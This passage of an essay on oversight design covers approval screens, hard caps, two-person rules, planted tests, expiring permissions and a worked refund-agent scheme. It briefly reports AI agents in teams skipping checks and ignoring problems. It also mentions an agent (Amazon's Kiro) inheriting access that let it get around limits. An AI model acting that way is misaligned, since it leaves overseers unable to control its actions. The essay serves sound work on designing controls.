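| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
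| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts by consequence seemed to help further, by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the plausible range runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

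In real work far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe, so people would probably look less carefully than these volunteers. The consequence screen is better, but it takes twice as long as a short description. An approver could answer about 108 requests an hour with it, compared with about 220 with the short description, so an organisation has time for good prompts only after it has cut the number of requests.

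The monitor that traces the files limits how well the screen works. In a separate test, that monitor found 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions directly, the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor also blocked actions when it lacked the evidence to judge them, whereas the usual habit is to approve when nothing looks wrong.

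### Limits nobody on the spot can waive

A block or a cap protects people even when every approver is tired, as long as the people handling requests can't change it or switch it off under pressure. Somebody with time to think sets the limit in advance. Coded locks on nuclear weapons work this way.

Some limits ban an action, and others cap a rate or a total. Caps on the total matter because individually acceptable approvals can add up to a total nobody would have accepted. The Israeli military dropped a cap of this kind after the Hamas attack, while the FAA imposed one on Boeing's monthly production.

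US law requires stockbrokers to have such caps. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. A broker's controls must now reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these limits, so customers can't turn them off, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

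### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest US brokers, had been subject to the rule for about a year when it lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC described what happened in an order of October 2013, its first case under the rule:

1. A technician copied new trading code to seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
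2. When the market opened, incoming orders set off the old function. It kept sending orders to the exchanges because it no longer had a working count of how many shares it had already traded.
3. From 212 customer orders, Knight made about four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes.
4. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Those servers then began to do the same thing.

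The Knight account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

Knight relied on people watching a screen instead. The screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

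Knight's loss is therefore strong evidence for having software enforce caps rather than only recording them in a policy or a database. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule, but a regulator can impose a fine like that only after the loss. Anyone who depends on a cap should test it by trying to exceed it with harmless orders.

Caps block legitimate orders on unusual days, and each blocked order brings a complaint. After enough quiet months, somebody will propose raising the caps. That decision should belong to someone who doesn't receive the complaints.

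### Floors on who decides

Organisations can also set a minimum rank or number of approvers. A *two-person rule* requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead. It works best against one person's mistake or wrongdoing, but only if the two people judge the request separately.

Hospital nurses who double-check medication often don't check independently. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the second check when the hospital required one, but the second nurse usually already knew the first one's answer. The researchers found no clear benefit from these required checks over a single check. Hiding the first nurse's answer adds little cost, although the hospital still pays for two people's time.

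Adding signers can also make each one feel less responsible, as with NASA's launch reviews. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in teams of AI agents doing software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and more often ignored problems or left them to others. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Teams behaved more safely when one agent was the safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification. The paper notes that Naumov and Tao (2025), who studied a different version of the problem, similarly concluded that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent it.

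AI agents may not respond to responsibility for the same reasons people do, so these results are only weak evidence about human teams. A named lead also attracts blame, and needs the power to stop the work. Otherwise the lead is only a "moral crumple zone", someone held responsible for failures they could not prevent.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets minimum legal requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. If a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU agreed that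 year delayed them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 requires developers to help overseers guard against over-reliance on the machine. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of cases per person, so an employer could have a trained overseer with a working stop button who still spends two seconds on each applicant.

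### Pentagon reviews and the Senate's defence bill

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, requires approval from much more senior people, but much less often. Senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve certain types of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces start using them. They do not approve individual shots.

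Senior review of each weapon gives the reviewers time to think, because they assess a few weapons rather than thousands of targets. But their approval covers every later shot, including shots in conditions they did not foresee. The Patriot's automatic mode failed in such conditions in Iraq. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that lacks a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would define what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and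 logic behind each choice of target, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment was meant to keep authority over lethal force with humans. That protects formal authority. The record-keeping could do more for real authority, because investigators could compare how long people spent on each target with what went wrong. Outsiders can't make that comparison for Mosul or Minab. Someone would still have to read the records, and the committee gave the testing work to a Pentagon office whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

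The committee's rules remain a proposal, because the bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Senate Democrats blocked it on 14 July over the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version eight days later, 216 to 212, after its Republican leaders tied the bill to a disputed voter-identification law (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House's text with the Senate committee's (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 17 November, Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the bill (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

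### Testing whether approvers still look

Airports measure screeners' attention directly by sometimes adding a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, a method called *threat image projection*. The screener learns immediately that the item was a test, whether they reported it or missed it. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, which they couldn't get from real bombs because there are so few.

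The planted images may also keep people alert by making targets less rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a company plants one test in every 100 requests, an approver sees about 11 dangerous-looking requests per 1,000 instead of one. The tests take about 1% of the approver's time.

A manager needs a fair number of tests before drawing conclusions. Suppose a good approver catches 80% of planted requests, and the manager investigates anyone who catches 12 or fewer out of 20. A good approver has a 3% chance of being investigated, and one whose detection rate has fallen to 50% has an 87% chance. The chance is 23% for an approver whose rate has fallen to 70%, so small declines take longer to detect.

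Planted tests fail if they look different from real dangers, because approvers learn to recognise the tests. They also become outdated as attackers change their methods, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Refusal rates are easier to collect but are much weaker evidence, although a sudden change in the rate is a good reason to read some cases.

Tests can reveal a drop in attention, but limiting workload may prevent one. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used an airport's records of planted images and found that screeners detected fewer of them during long spells at the machine when bags arrived quickly. Under EU rules, a screener facing a steady flow of bags should normally view images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do other work for at least ten minutes.

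US federal regulations limit how many slides a laboratory technician can review. In the 1980s, journalists found that some laboratories paid technicians by the slide to look for cervical cancer, and that overworked technicians missed cases. Each technician may now review at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to review that many, which leaves almost five minutes per slide. Laboratories must also have someone recheck at least 10% of the cases that technicians judged normal, and they may not use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target.

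A daily limit on how many documents one person can approve makes a backlog visible. At GMAC, a limit of 50 a day would have left most of Jeffrey Stephan's foreclosure papers unsigned, and managers would have had to hire more people or file fewer cases. The visible backlog also makes the limit unpopular, so the managers whose work it delays should not be able to weaken it.

### Permissions that end or that someone has to earn

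A permission with an end date stops unless somebody makes the case for keeping it. Without an end date, it continues while everybody is busy, until somebody finds the time to withdraw it.

The Patriot Act included some powers with end dates and some without. Congress set an end date for the expanded power to demand business records through a secret court. It renewed the power several times, narrowed it in 2015 and let it expire in March 2020. The change that let FBI field offices sign national security letters had no end date, and it outlasted the scandal over them. The end dates repeatedly forced Congress to vote on the business-records power, though politics also had a lot to do with the difference, since leaks had made that power notorious. Renewals can become routine too, especially if letting a permission lapse would stop work.

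An override log records who bypassed a safeguard, when and why. If each warning that commanders bypassed before the Minab strike had gone the same day to an officer outside the campaign, that officer would have had no deadline to meet and could have asked for a new satellite image. Reviewing overrides this way takes staff, and it fails if overrides are so common that nobody reads the reports.

Organisations also need outside auditors to examine the cases they didn't log. The inspectors who read the FBI's files on national security letters, for example, found many violations that staff never reported. Outside audits are slow and disruptive, so it is better to audit a sample of cases than all of them.

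Utah is trying a delegation that the machine has to earn. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review's October 2026 article *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, supervision loosens in three stages:

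| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The early stages should catch common faults, but could easily miss rare ones. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, the doctor would have a 61% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones in the first 100 patients and an 8% chance of seeing none in the first 500. The short list of mild treatments is an important part of the design because it limits the damage from errors the doctor hasn't yet seen.

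Because a count of patients measures experience rather than quality, any scheme of this kind should state in advance how many errors the doctor must find to delay the next stage or bring back the previous one. Otherwise, supervision may loosen on schedule regardless of what the doctor finds.

### A worked scheme for an agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a day, worth about £68,000 in total. These figures are invented.

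| Refund | Who decides | Number a day |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £50, nothing unusual | The agent, after an automated reviewer has checked the request | 1,782 |
| Up to £50, but doubtful | One person | 18 |
| £50 to £500 | One person | 190 |
| Above £500 | Two people, neither of whom sees the other's answer | 10 |

A small refund counts as doubtful if the automated reviewer can't classify it confidently, or if the refund would bring the customer's 30-day total above £150. The agent waits an hour before paying a small refund so that staff can cancel a batch if they notice a fault.

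The payment system never sends a refund to an account other than the one that paid, and never refunds more than the price of the order. The agent can't change its own limits or edit its log. The shop enforces these rules with a login that neither the agent nor the refunds team has, so the agent can't inherit the access it would need to get around them, the way Amazon's Kiro inherited its access.

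*Caps.* The agent normally pays about £36,000 a day in small refunds without human approval, and up to £3,000 in its busiest hour. The payment system stops it at £4,500 in any hour or £45,000 in a day, and only the finance director can restart it. If a fault made the agent pay a £20 refund every second, it would pay out £576,000 in an eight-hour night without a cap. The hourly cap would stop it in under four minutes.

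*Attention.* A reviewer spends about four minutes on each request. The screen shows the order, the agent's reason for referring it and the combined effect, such as "This would bring the customer's refunds this month to £640 on orders worth £700." Five reviewers handle up to 60 requests each per day. The daily total is 238, including second opinions on large refunds and ten planted false claims, so each reviewer handles about 48, which leaves some room for busy days. At £20 an hour, the reviewers' time costs about £320 a day, less than 0.5% of the money refunded.

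Each reviewer gets two planted claims a day. After ten working days, the manager looks into anyone who has caught 12 or fewer of the 20, starting with that person's workload. The shop also sends the automated reviewer 100 planted claims a month, including mistakes the agent has made, since the automated reviewer is most likely to make those too.

*Audit.* Someone outside the refunds team reads 18 of the small refunds each day, about 1%. If the auditor finds three or more wrong in a working week, the agent has to wait three days before paying each small refund until the team finds the cause. An agent that gets 5% of small refunds wrong has an 83% chance of triggering this delay in any week, and one that gets 0.5% wrong has about a 1% chance.

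The agent earns its permission in stages. It starts with 300 requests a day, while staff handle the rest as before. People approve its first 500 refunds one by one. For the next 2,000, the agent decides and people check each decision during a one-day hold. The agent moves to the full scheme only if no more than ten of those 2,000 decisions were wrong. At 300 a day, these stages take less than two weeks.

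The agent's permission expires after 90 days. To renew it, the refunds manager gives the finance director and the auditor the error rates, the planted-test results and every override. The renewal form shows the original limits beside the current ones, so that nobody mistakes a rise from £75 to £90 for a small change when the limit began at £50. If nobody renews the permission, small refunds go out after a three-day hold. The delay would annoy customers enough for someone to act, but it wouldn't send 1,800 extra requests a day to five people, who would have little choice but to approve them unread.

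The scheme can miss fraud that is spread across many small claims. If 300 false customers each claimed £45 over two weeks, they would take £13,500 without reaching any of the caps, and the auditor would probably see only two or three of the claims. To detect this, the shop would need software that checks for shared addresses or repeated wording across accounts.

Growth is a harder test of this design. If the number of refunds between £50 and £500 doubled, the reviewers would each reach their limit of 60 requests a day and customers would complain about the wait. The shop could hire more reviewers, or it could ask to raise the £50 threshold at the next renewal, when the people deciding would have the audit results. If a manager quietly let each reviewer take 90 requests a day instead, the planted claims would probably reveal a serious drop in attention within about two weeks.
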